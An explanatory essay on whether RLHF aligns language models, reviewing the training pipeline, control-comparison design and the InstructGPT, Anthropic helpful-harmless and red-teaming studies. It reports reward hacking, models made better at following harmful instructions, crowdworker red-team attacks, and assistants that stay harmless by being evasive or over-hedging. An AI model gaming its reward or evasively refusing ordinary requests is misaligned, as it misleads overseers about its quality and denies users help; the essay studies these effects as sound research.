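# Does RLHF align language models? The control studies that exist and those that are missing

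## What RLHF does and what a control comparison would show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. They show people two or more outputs, ask which is better, fit a scoring model to the choices, and train the system to produce outputs that score well. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to language models that summarise text. It became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022, and it now gets much of the credit for turning programs that only continue text into assistants that answer questions and decline dangerous requests.

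A finished assistant has gone through several kinds of training, and any of them could have produced the behaviour people like, so it is hard to establish whether that behaviour should be credited to RLHF. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the question of what RLHF gives a model "still hard to answer".

### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

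Training begins with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Such a model can reproduce many facts but is awkward to use. When given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gives the name and the dates of two terms in office, then stops. Lambert uses the pair to show what training after the base stage does. Both outputs contain the right name, so the improvement in this example is in the form of the answer. Tülu 3 went through several stages of training, so the comparison cannot show which stage produced the improvement.

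The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the base model to imitate these answers token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the source of the recipe that most later work builds on. Imitation is limited as a way to teach tone, tact and harmlessness, because these seldom have one correct wording that a person could write out. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

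To collect comparisons, developers have the SFT model write several answers to each prompt, and human labellers rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy. The data are also ambiguous about why an answer was preferred. Liu and colleagues print a pair from PRISM, a public collection of preferences over model answers, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't show whether that was because it was correct, longer, more polite or more cautious.

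The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. They train it to minimise

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the response the labeller preferred, y⁻ is the one the labeller rejected, the average runs over all comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The σ term is the reward model's predicted probability that a labeller will choose y⁺, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If two responses have equal scores the prediction is 50%. A gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. When the gap is 1 and the labeller does choose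 the higher-scoring response, the loss for that pair is 0.31; when the labeller chooses the other one, it is 1.31, and training shifts the scores accordingly.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 8 means nothing by itself. The loss has no term for truth or safety. The score estimates which answer a labeller would pick, so it tracks correctness only as far as the labellers' choices did.

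Reinforcement learning comes last. The model receives new prompts, writes its own responses, and gets a score for each from the reward model; an algorithm, in InstructGPT's case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is

J(π) = average of ( r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average runs over prompts x from a training set and over responses y that the current model writes. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence of the trained model from its starting point: zero if the two behave identically, and larger the more the trained model favours responses that the SFT model rarely gave. The positive number β sets the price of moving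 away. (InstructGPT's main version adds one more term, a constant γ times the average log-probability of ordinary pretraining text, to limit losses on standard language tests.)

The penalty is there because the reward only approximates the quality it is meant to encourage. A reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it learned from and still overrate some unusual responses, and optimisation pushes the language model towards those responses. The language model then begins to write things that were rare or absent in the comparison data, where no labeller checked the scores. This is usually called reward hacking, a rise in measured reward without the intended quality. Liu and colleagues list its common forms as repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated answers.

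For a given reward model, the policy that maximises J has a known form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^( r(x, y)/β )

Ideal RLHF reweights what the SFT model could already write. With β at 0.5, if one response scores 1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e², about 7.4. A response with no probability under the SFT model still has none afterwards. Real training only approximates this optimum, but *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible finding from small controlled experiments with checkable rewards, that reinforcement learning succeeds when the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. It is therefore quite possible that a better prompt, or drawing several answers and keeping the best, could achieve much of what people attribute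 to RLHF without the training.

### Direct preference optimisation, and what "RLHF" has come to mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without the reinforcement learning. The formula for the ideal policy can be turned round, so that the reward becomes β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. A developer can therefore put the log ratios where the rewards stood in the reward model's loss, and train the language model itself to minimise

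− log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on a fixed set of answers, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports performance similar to or better than that of existing RLHF algorithms. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, estimates that DPO gets roughly 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. RLHF uses an explicit reward model and learns from responses the model writes during training, so if an RLHF model beats a DPO model, either difference could be the reason.

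Post-training, which covers everything done to a base model to make it an assistant, has grown well beyond these steps. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. In 2023, Llama 2 went through repeated rounds of RLHF with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A year later, Llama 3 used no online reinforcement learning. Its reward model only filtered sampled responses for SFT, which was followed by DPO. Tülu 3 followed SFT and DPO with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for example by confirming a final answer in mathematics or running tests on code. Several 2026 systems, including DeepSeek V4, train ten or more specialist models and then train a single general model to match them.

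Reward also comes from more sources now. Lambert notes that much of the "human" feedback now comes from AI judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds rubric rewards, for which an AI judge marks a response against a list of explicit criteria. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, finds that preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly" and is often absent from the training of reasoning models and software agents.

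A training stage can still be called RLHF when it is quite different from the 2022 recipe. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an open eight-stage recipe from Amazon whose last stage is called RLHF. The team collected no new human judgements for that stage. They scored the responses with an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and took the prompts from an older public dataset without using its human preference labels in the training.

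Commercial developers disclose less. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in its published constitution and mentions crowd workers who help through preference selection, but it does not say what each stage contributed. A claim that RLHF made a model safer may therefore refer to a single stage or to everything that happened after pretraining. A causal claim needs the narrow sense of RLHF, which is reinforcement learning against a reward model built from human comparisons.

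### Alignment, and three things that resemble it

Ouyang and colleagues aimed to train models that follow the user's intentions, both explicit (do what the instruction says) and implicit (stay truthful, avoid harm). To make this measurable, they borrowed three criteria from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which defines an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) loosely describes a helpful assistant as one that tries to answer every non-harmful question concisely and asks for clarification when necessary. An honest assistant gives accurate information, including about itself, and a harmless one causes no offence and gives no dangerous assistance.

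*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a recent tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), defines alignment as a guarantee of outcomes that the user intended or preferred, without side effects such as deception or manipulation. Intended and preferred outcomes can differ. A person who wants a correct tax return may well prefer the draft with the larger refund. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* uses what people would value on reflection as its standard. This is stricter than what a labeller picks in a minute or two, which is what the reward model is trained on. In one of the founding projects, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

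The comparisons directly measure approval, meaning how often human judges prefer or accept a response, whether or not it is correct or safe. Approval is evidence of alignment, and sometimes good evidence, because people notice when a model ignores their instructions. It is also the main measure in most of this literature. Ouyang and colleagues say that their main metric is labeller preference, and that the labellers did not write the prompts, so they partly had to guess what the users intended. The researchers also had no way to compare a model's statements with its beliefs, so instead of honesty they measured truthfulness, by counting invented facts and by scoring answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

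Fluency is how well a text reads and holds together. A model acquires most of it before any human judges its answers. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists language fluency among the things pretraining builds, along with world knowledge and broad capabilities. The standard measure at that stage is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of a text; lower values mean better prediction. After RLHF, evaluators switch to win rates, the share of comparisons that a model's answers win. The two scales have no common unit, and a win rate may rise because a judge likes an answer's presentation, such as tidy headings and a warm tone.

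Capability, finally, is what a model can do, such as solve an equation or find a bug. A more capable model often looks better aligned because it fails less, but it may be no more honest about its failures. A model can also gain approval without gaining skill, which seems to have happened in the RLHF stage of Chang and colleagues. That stage raised the model's win rate by 14.4 points on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where an AI judges answers to open-ended prompts. The mathematics and instruction-following scores that the team monitored during the run moved by at most 1.3 points. The stated aim of the stage included harmless answers, but none of the benchmarks in the evaluation tests for harm or honesty, so the effect on harmlessness is unknown.

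### Measuring the effect of one stage

The effect of RLHF is the difference between a model that went through the stage and a model identical to it in every respect except that it did not. Write q(M) for the share of test prompts on which model M shows some desired behaviour, say correcting a false premise in the user's question. Then

effect of RLHF = q(SFT, then RLHF) − q(SFT alone)

with the same base model, the same demonstrations, the same test prompts and the same scoring on both sides. The second model is a control arm, a term from medical trials for the group that receives everything but the treatment under test.

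An invented example shows how much the choice of control matters. Suppose the base model corrects the false premise on 20% of prompts, and on 45% when a well-written instruction precedes each prompt. After SFT the figure is 65%, and after RLHF it is 72%. The final model improves on the base model by 52 points, but the RLHF stage contributed only 7 of them. A good prompt alone would have gained 25 points, and SFT gains 20 more than the prompt does.

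The SFT model failed on 35% of prompts, so RLHF's seven-point improvement removed a fifth of its failures, which could matter a great deal if those were the dangerous ones. But with 200 test prompts for each model, drawn independently, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about nine points. The effect of RLHF would then be statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the 52-point headline difference would still be clear. With 1,000 prompts each, the margin falls to about four points. The seven-point figure also depends on the training that came before RLHF. If the developers had applied RLHF directly to the base model, it might have produced much of the gain that here came from SFT.

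Chang and colleagues measured Amazon's model before and after RLHF. Its win rate in creative-writing comparisons against a fixed older model rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. GLM-4.5-Air, a finished assistant that another developer built on the same base model, scored 60.3%. Anyone who compared only the two finished assistants would have found Amazon's recipe worse at creative writing and might have blamed its preference training, even though that stage had raised the score by 14.4 points. A comparison of whole pipelines can therefore understate a stage's effect as well as overstate it. The 14.4-point gain is still a measure of approval, from a single AI judge.

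A checkpoint that RLHF has not influenced is not always available. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. When the best model from one round writes the SFT examples for the next, as in Llama 3, the SFT checkpoint of a later round already reflects the influence of the reward model. Subtracting that checkpoint's score then removes part of the effect being measured. Some developers do have suitable comparison models, or models close to them. Anthropic gives outside testers versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, but the purpose is to assess risk, and harmlessness training may involve more than RLHF.

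Leaving out the RLHF stage is only one possible control. If RLHF beats SFT by seven points, the gain could still come from the reward model picking out good answers that the SFT model already gives occasionally. Best-of-n sampling tests this without changing the model's weights, by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. A behaviour that turns up in one response out of five will appear at least once in ten independent draws about 89% of the time, and a good reward model will score it highest. It's also possible that what the reward measures hardly matters, if any round of reinforcement learning makes answers longer or more decisive and judges like that. A placebo reward tests this by keeping the training but replacing the learned reward with a random score or a score for length alone. An oracle reward replaces human opinion with the true answer, on tasks where one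 exists. If the oracle-trained model is right more often but judges like the model trained on human opinion just as much, their approval was a poor guide to correctness. A full experiment would run all these arms from the same starting checkpoint.

| Control arm | What the comparison model is | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted base model | The base model with instructions or worked examples in its prompt, and no further training | The behaviour was already in the base model and needed only the right request |
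| SFT model | The checkpoint from which RLHF started, or that checkpoint after an equal amount of further imitation training | Imitating good answers does the work, or more training of any kind would |
| Best-of-n | The SFT model, with the reward model choosing among n of its responses | The gain comes from selecting answers the model already gives; reinforcement learning only saves the cost of sampling |
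| Placebo reward | The SFT model after the same reinforcement learning on a random score or on length alone | Any reinforcement learning, or a change of length and style, gives the same gain |
| Oracle reward | The SFT model after the same reinforcement learning on a reward computed from the true answer | Human judgement steers the training towards answers that convince people, at the expense of answers that are right |

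## What the founding studies compared

Three studies from 2022 supplied most of the early evidence that RLHF improves language models. Only OpenAI's InstructGPT study included a model whose training stopped after SFT. The other two came from Anthropic, which then applied reinforcement learning without an SFT stage, so its researchers compared RLHF models mainly with prompted ones. The study designs still matter because they determine which part of each improvement we can credit to RLHF, though the models are weak by present standards and their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

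### The arms of the InstructGPT study

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, in three sizes: 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, usually written 1.3B, 6B and 175B. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) At each size they compared five arms:

- GPT-3 as it stood
- GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, a text placed before the user's request to put the model into an instruction-following mode
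- the SFT model, which imitated the labellers' demonstrations
- a PPO model, which went through reinforcement learning against the reward model
- a PPO-ptx model, which had the same training with ordinary pretraining text mixed in

The name InstructGPT refers to the PPO-ptx models. The researchers also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. These two comparisons test whether any instruction data would have worked as well as OpenAI's own.

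The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points) and to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time (±4 points). Against the 175B SFT model, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, while the FLAN and T0 models won 29.8% and 26.8%. Labellers also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3.

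On the Bradley–Terry scale that reward models use, the few-shot prefix closed about half of the distance between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without further training. InstructGPT's 85% preference rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.73, and its 71% rate over prompted GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 0.90. Two researchers had spent an hour each finding the prefix. The margins of error for the 71% against prompted GPT-3 and the 73.4% against the SFT model overlap, so these figures alone wouldn't show that SFT beat the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues rank SFT above prompting because it did better when they compared every arm with a common baseline.

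Adding pretraining text to one of the two reinforcement learning arms made little difference to labeller preference but a large difference to scores on some standard tests. On SQuADv2, which asks questions about a passage, the 175B PPO model scored 52.0 out of 100 when it had worked examples in its prompt. GPT-3 scored 69.8, and PPO-ptx, the arm with pretraining text, scored 69.9. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". Their labellers were comparing answers to customers' prompts, and their preferences barely reflected the drop of nearly 18 points in reading comprehension.

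### The stage effect, measure by measure

The best-known truthfulness result from InstructGPT concerns closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the output should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT made up information on 21% of these tasks and GPT-3 on 41%. These figures compare the finished model with the base model, so SFT and reinforcement learning both contributed to the difference. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced the models, also gives the figures for SFT.

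| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Output appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

The SFT model made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT, which also had reinforcement learning, a difference of 9.4 percentage points. SFT accounts for the whole improvement over GPT-3 on this measure. The post gives 17.2% for InstructGPT and the paper gives 21%, but the SFT model's rate is well below both. The post gives no margins of error and pools the three model sizes. Only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain, so the samples may be small.

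The increase has at least two possible explanations. When collecting the training comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness, so the reward model could have learned to favour a fuller answer with an invented detail over a sparse one without it. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that the labellers wrote themselves, and a model that imitates short answers has fewer chances to make something up. The study did not include a separate control for either explanation.

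The TruthfulQA results suggest the opposite. SFT brought no gain over GPT-3, and InstructGPT scored about twice as high as either, so the improvement seems to come from the reinforcement learning stage. Part of the improvement, though, is in how informative the answers are. In the automatic scores for the 175B models, 51.5% of the SFT model's answers were true but only 27.1% were both true and informative, compared with 71.2% and 68.9% for InstructGPT. The gain is therefore about 20 points for truth alone and about 42 points for truth and informativeness together. Both figures are probably too high, since Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic metric overstated the gains of the PPO models.

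The result also depends on the prompt and the model's size. When the prompt included worked examples and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the 175B SFT model gave true answers 85.2% of the time and InstructGPT 61.0%, although InstructGPT's answers were still more often both true and informative. At 1.3B, human evaluators rated InstructGPT slightly below GPT-3. The pretraining mix may have caused this exception, since in the automatic scores the 1.3B PPO model gave true and informative answers 52.4% of the time without the mix and 28.5% with it.

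SFT had already produced most of the improvement on the other two measures, with 6.9 of the 9.1 points gained in appropriateness and 0.034 of the 0.037 reduction in toxicity. The toxicity figures in the table match the paper's automatic scores for 175B models that had been told to be respectful. Without that instruction, InstructGPT scored 0.234, about the same as GPT-3, while SFT scored 0.211. When the models were told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400, GPT-3 0.285 and SFT 0.256. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Human evaluators also rated the SFT model the least toxic, but they liked its text least and thought it fitted the opening badly. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it may have written very short or degenerate continuations, which would make its low toxicity less impressive.

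Ouyang and colleagues measured social bias with pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a pronoun. A model with no preference gives each sentence a probability of one half, which is an entropy of 1 bit, and a stronger preference lowers the entropy. On Winogender, a set of such pairs about occupations, the 175B GPT-3 scored 0.735, SFT 0.503 and InstructGPT 0.737. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3, but it looks much less biased than SFT. PPO without the pretraining mix reached only 0.618, so the mix probably explains part of the difference from SFT. The measure is crude because it reflects how certain a model is, whether or not its choice follows a stereotype.

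### What differed besides the reinforcement learning

The 73.4% win rate over SFT is the founding studies' closest estimate of the effect of the RLHF stage alone, but the two arms also differed in other ways.

The largest difference is in the human data. The SFT model learned from demonstrations on 12,725 prompts. The reward model learned from rankings on another dataset of 33,207 prompts. With the minimum of four answers per prompt, that makes about 199,000 ranked pairs before the researchers dropped ties. The RLHF arm used both datasets. An SFT model also trained on demonstrations for the additional prompts might have closed some of the gap, but the study did not test one.

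The additional prompts were also more like the test prompts, which came from customers. Labellers had written 89% of the SFT prompts, and only 1,430 came from customers. Customers supplied 80% of the reward model's prompts and all 31,144 of the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The RLHF arm was therefore trained on far more requests of the kind used in the test. None of these came from the test customers, because the data were split by customer. The RLHF arm also used more computation, at about 60 petaflop/s-days for the 175B PPO-ptx model compared with 4.9 for SFT.

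Using this extra data is arguably the point of RLHF. If rankings are cheaper than demonstrations, a developer with a fixed budget should collect rankings. That is a good argument for the whole procedure, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the difference, since the developer could also have used the rankings to choose good answers for further imitation.

The RLHF models didn't start from the SFT model used as the baseline, either. Ouyang and colleagues trained the baseline on the demonstrations for 16 epochs (passes through the data). They started reinforcement learning from a separate checkpoint, trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, which the main comparisons leave out. This probably makes little difference to the approval result, which may even understate the gain from RLHF, because longer SFT training had raised human ratings. The difference matters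 more for made-up information, because if the two-epoch checkpoint already produced more of it than the baseline, reinforcement learning did not cause the whole 9.4-point rise.

The researchers also used the reward model's scores to choose the final SFT checkpoint, the few-shot prefix, and the FLAN and T0 checkpoints. This is reasonable for a test of approval, since it selects controls that should do well by roughly the judges' standard. But the SFT arm was therefore not free of preference data, so subtracting its score from the PPO score removes a little of what the reward model contributed. Nor did anyone choose the controls for truthfulness or safety, and a different SFT checkpoint might have been less popular but more accurate. The PPO models had a slight advantage because the researchers chose their final checkpoints by human quality ratings, which are closer to the main outcome than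 reward model scores are.

These flaws don't all bias the findings in the same direction, and they don't debunk a result this large.

A bias in the design would have to be strong to produce the whole gap between 73.4% and 50%, but no one knows how much of that gap would remain in a matched comparison.

### Who judged the answers

About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers used to train the reward model and judged the finished models. InstructGPT may therefore have learned only this team's tastes.

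Ouyang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the training labellers' preferences carry over to other labellers. They hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers. They also divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the four groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The drop is small, so the preferences carry over from one set of labellers to another.

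This rules out a model that pleases only its own trainers, but not errors that most labellers share. If people generally mistake confident or thorough answers for correct ones, both groups will make the same mistake and agree with each other. The new labellers came from the same two hiring channels as the old ones and also judged requests that other people had written. They had not taken the screening test for sensitivity to harmful content, which makes them slightly more independent but no better able to check facts.

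The change in instructions between training and evaluation counts more strongly in the study's favour. The instructions for the training labels put helpfulness first, while those for the final evaluation put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. InstructGPT therefore won by a somewhat stricter standard than the one it was trained on. But labellers could penalise only the falsehoods they noticed, and 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is often no fact to check.

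Training a model on reasonable preferences can reinforce a bad habit, as one published example shows. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in like a magnet. InstructGPT wrote that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately, and listed possibilities from a crack to complete destruction. Almost anyone would choose the second answer, although it hedges about something fairly obvious. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they told labellers to reward epistemic humility.

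### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a different control. Anthropic prompted models of up to 52B parameters with helpful, honest and harmless dialogues, then trained each model to behave the same way without the prompt, a step known as context distillation. The resulting models were both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the control, which makes the design cleaner than OpenAI's in one respect. But because the control is close to a prompted base model, the study can't show whether imitating good human answers would have done as well.

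Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. A model with a lead of Δ points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of comparisons, and a lead of 174 points equals a gap of 1 in reward-model score. The RLHF models beat the 52B context-distilled model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Models retrained about weekly on fresh comparisons did better still. Those models had more data, and the crowdworkers had probably improved over time, so the researchers added an experiment that held dataset size and other settings fixed.

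The study's most informative comparison is between models trained with RLHF on human preferences for helpfulness alone and models trained on preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful output. Both kinds went through reinforcement learning on human preferences, so the difference must come from which preferences the training rewarded. This is some evidence against the idea that any round of reinforcement learning makes a model safer, although it isn't a placebo test, since both rewards carried real information.

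The researchers also checked whether a model was exploiting the quirks of one reward model. They split the comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the language model and the other only to score it. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, so some of the measured gain did not appear in the independent scores. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem. The same pool of crowdworkers labelled both halves of the data, and the test would not detect a mistake common to both.

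Such mistakes were quite likely. The crowdworkers were told to reward honest answers, but the researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. The reward model was 86% accurate on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but its three most confident errors were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, it scored a polished account of the US presidential election that gave the wrong number of electors far above an answer that admitted ignorance and suggested a search. The researchers had written both answers themselves, so neither was typical of the reward model's training data.

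Results on other measures were mixed. RLHF raised TruthfulQA scores for large models, and the gain grew with size. It made descriptions of all racial and religious groups more positive but didn't remove the differences between them. Small models scored worse on standard language tests after RLHF, while the 13B and 52B models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same when it did. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers advise caution about this result.

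### Red teaming four kinds of model

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) applied it to four kinds of model at three sizes (2.7B, 13B and 52B), for twelve arms in total. The plain model had only one example dialogue in its prompt, to make it converse. The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The rejection-sampling model drew 16 responses from the prompted model and kept the two that a reward model scored as least harmful, a form of best-of-n. The RLHF model started from the prompted model and was trained against the same reward model.

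The design is valuable because rejection sampling and RLHF shared a reward model. Both used the same information about human preferences, so a difference between them cannot come from one having better labels. The researchers assigned attackers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were facing. The 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts, with more than 1,100 in every arm. But about 50 people made about 80% of the attempts, so the results depend more on a few attackers' habits than they would if the attempts were spread evenly.

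The prompted models were not significantly harder to attack than the plain ones. This contradicted Anthropic's earlier work with fixed test questions, in which the same kind of prompt had seemed to make models safer. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no trend with size. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size.

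For harmlessness, using the reward model to choose among existing answers worked at least as well as training against it. Ganguli and colleagues expected the two methods to behave similarly, though RLHF needs more compute for training and less when the model is used. They also found that the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive. A model that evades every question is very hard to attack but of little use. The experiment did not score how helpful the answers were, so RLHF may have left the model more useful but somewhat less safe than rejection sampling did.

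The scoring also favours the rejection sampling and RLHF arms over the plain and prompted ones. The comparisons above use the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation, and those scores came from the same reward model that rejection sampling and RLHF were optimising. The attackers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, are a more independent measure, though attackers may misjudge how harmful an answer is. The trend with size is also confounded, because the researchers paired each model with a reward model of its own size. The 52B RLHF model may have been safer because its reward model was better. Rejection sampling used the same pairing and showed no trend, so a better reward model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless rejection sampling had little room left to improve.

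### Preference data and reinforcement learning

The studies are strong evidence that training on human comparisons produces assistants people prefer to prompted base models. Two companies found this with different base models, labellers and instructions. The prompts were basic by later standards, but in the InstructGPT study people also preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model.

The founding studies also provide good evidence that the content of the comparisons steers behaviour. Anthropic's models became harder to misuse when the comparisons penalised harm, and easier to misuse when they rewarded only helpfulness. Similarly, InstructGPT, whose training labels put helpfulness first, produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when someone asked for it. RLHF brought the models closer to what the labellers rewarded, so whether that counts as alignment depends on the labels.

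The case for reinforcement learning itself is much weaker. In the one study with an SFT arm, the RLHF arm had more human data, and that data was closer to the test. In the red-teaming study, both arms used the same reward model, and using it to select responses without further training produced a system that was harder to attack than the RLHF model. None of the three studies replaced the reward with a meaningless one or with one based on the true answer. When OpenAI's labellers could check answers directly against the source text, they found that the SFT model made up less than the RLHF model.

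## How far prompting, sampling and pretraining go without RLHF

In the InstructGPT study, a prompt alone closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and the finished model. Later researchers took such alternatives to RLHF much further. Some wrote better prompts, others sampled many answers and kept the best, and a few changed the pretraining text. If one of these methods produces a behaviour, that behaviour is no longer evidence that RLHF was necessary, though RLHF may still be a more efficient way to get it.

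### Prompted base models

The 14-example prompt in Anthropic's red-teaming study came from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Its 4,600 words are invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it quickly, before they had any tests to tune it on. The team then wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer models of up to 52B parameters favoured. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models benefited more. Accuracy rose even on the harmlessness questions, although the assistant in the prompt never refuses a dangerous request. The base models had apparently learned a good deal from ordinary text about how a well-behaved assistant acts, so the prompt only had to elicit that behaviour.

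The human comparisons in that study are less informative because every model in them had a prompt or had learned to imitate one. The researchers left out unprompted models because these would probably not have kept to a conversational format. They also doubted that prompting could fully align a model. A prompted model may imitate the tone of an honest expert but still misrepresent itself, for example by implying that it can book a flight.

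In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), base models given a much shorter prompt scored about as well as chat models trained with RLHF. The method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three worked examples before the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness, factuality and other qualities of answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests, both from 1 to 5. Across all six qualities, the Llama 2 70B base model averaged 3.33 with a bare question-and-answer template and 4.74 with URIAL. Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta built on the same base model with SFT and RLHF, averaged 4.67. On safety alone, URIAL raised the base model's score from 1.50 to 4.96, against 5.00 for the chat model. The 7B base model averaged 4.33 with URIAL, against 4.47 for the 7B chat model.

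This is an impressive result for three examples, but RLHF influenced how those examples were written. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and similar assistants often answer in lists, which they attributed to reward models trained on human feedback, and they rewrote their examples in that style. URIAL therefore shows that a base model can copy the style of an RLHF model once someone has seen what RLHF produces, but not that anyone would have found that style without RLHF.

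Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They had the 7B chat model write an answer and checked, at each position, which token the base model ranked highest. The base model's top-ranked token was the same 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most concerned style and caution, such as "However" and "sorry". This suggests that the knowledge in an answer comes mostly from pretraining, but it is weaker evidence that later training changed little. In a 200-token answer, the base model's top-ranked token would still differ about 45 times, and a single token near the start can decide whether the rest is a refusal or a set of instructions. The base model was also given the chat model's preceding words at every step, rather than its own.

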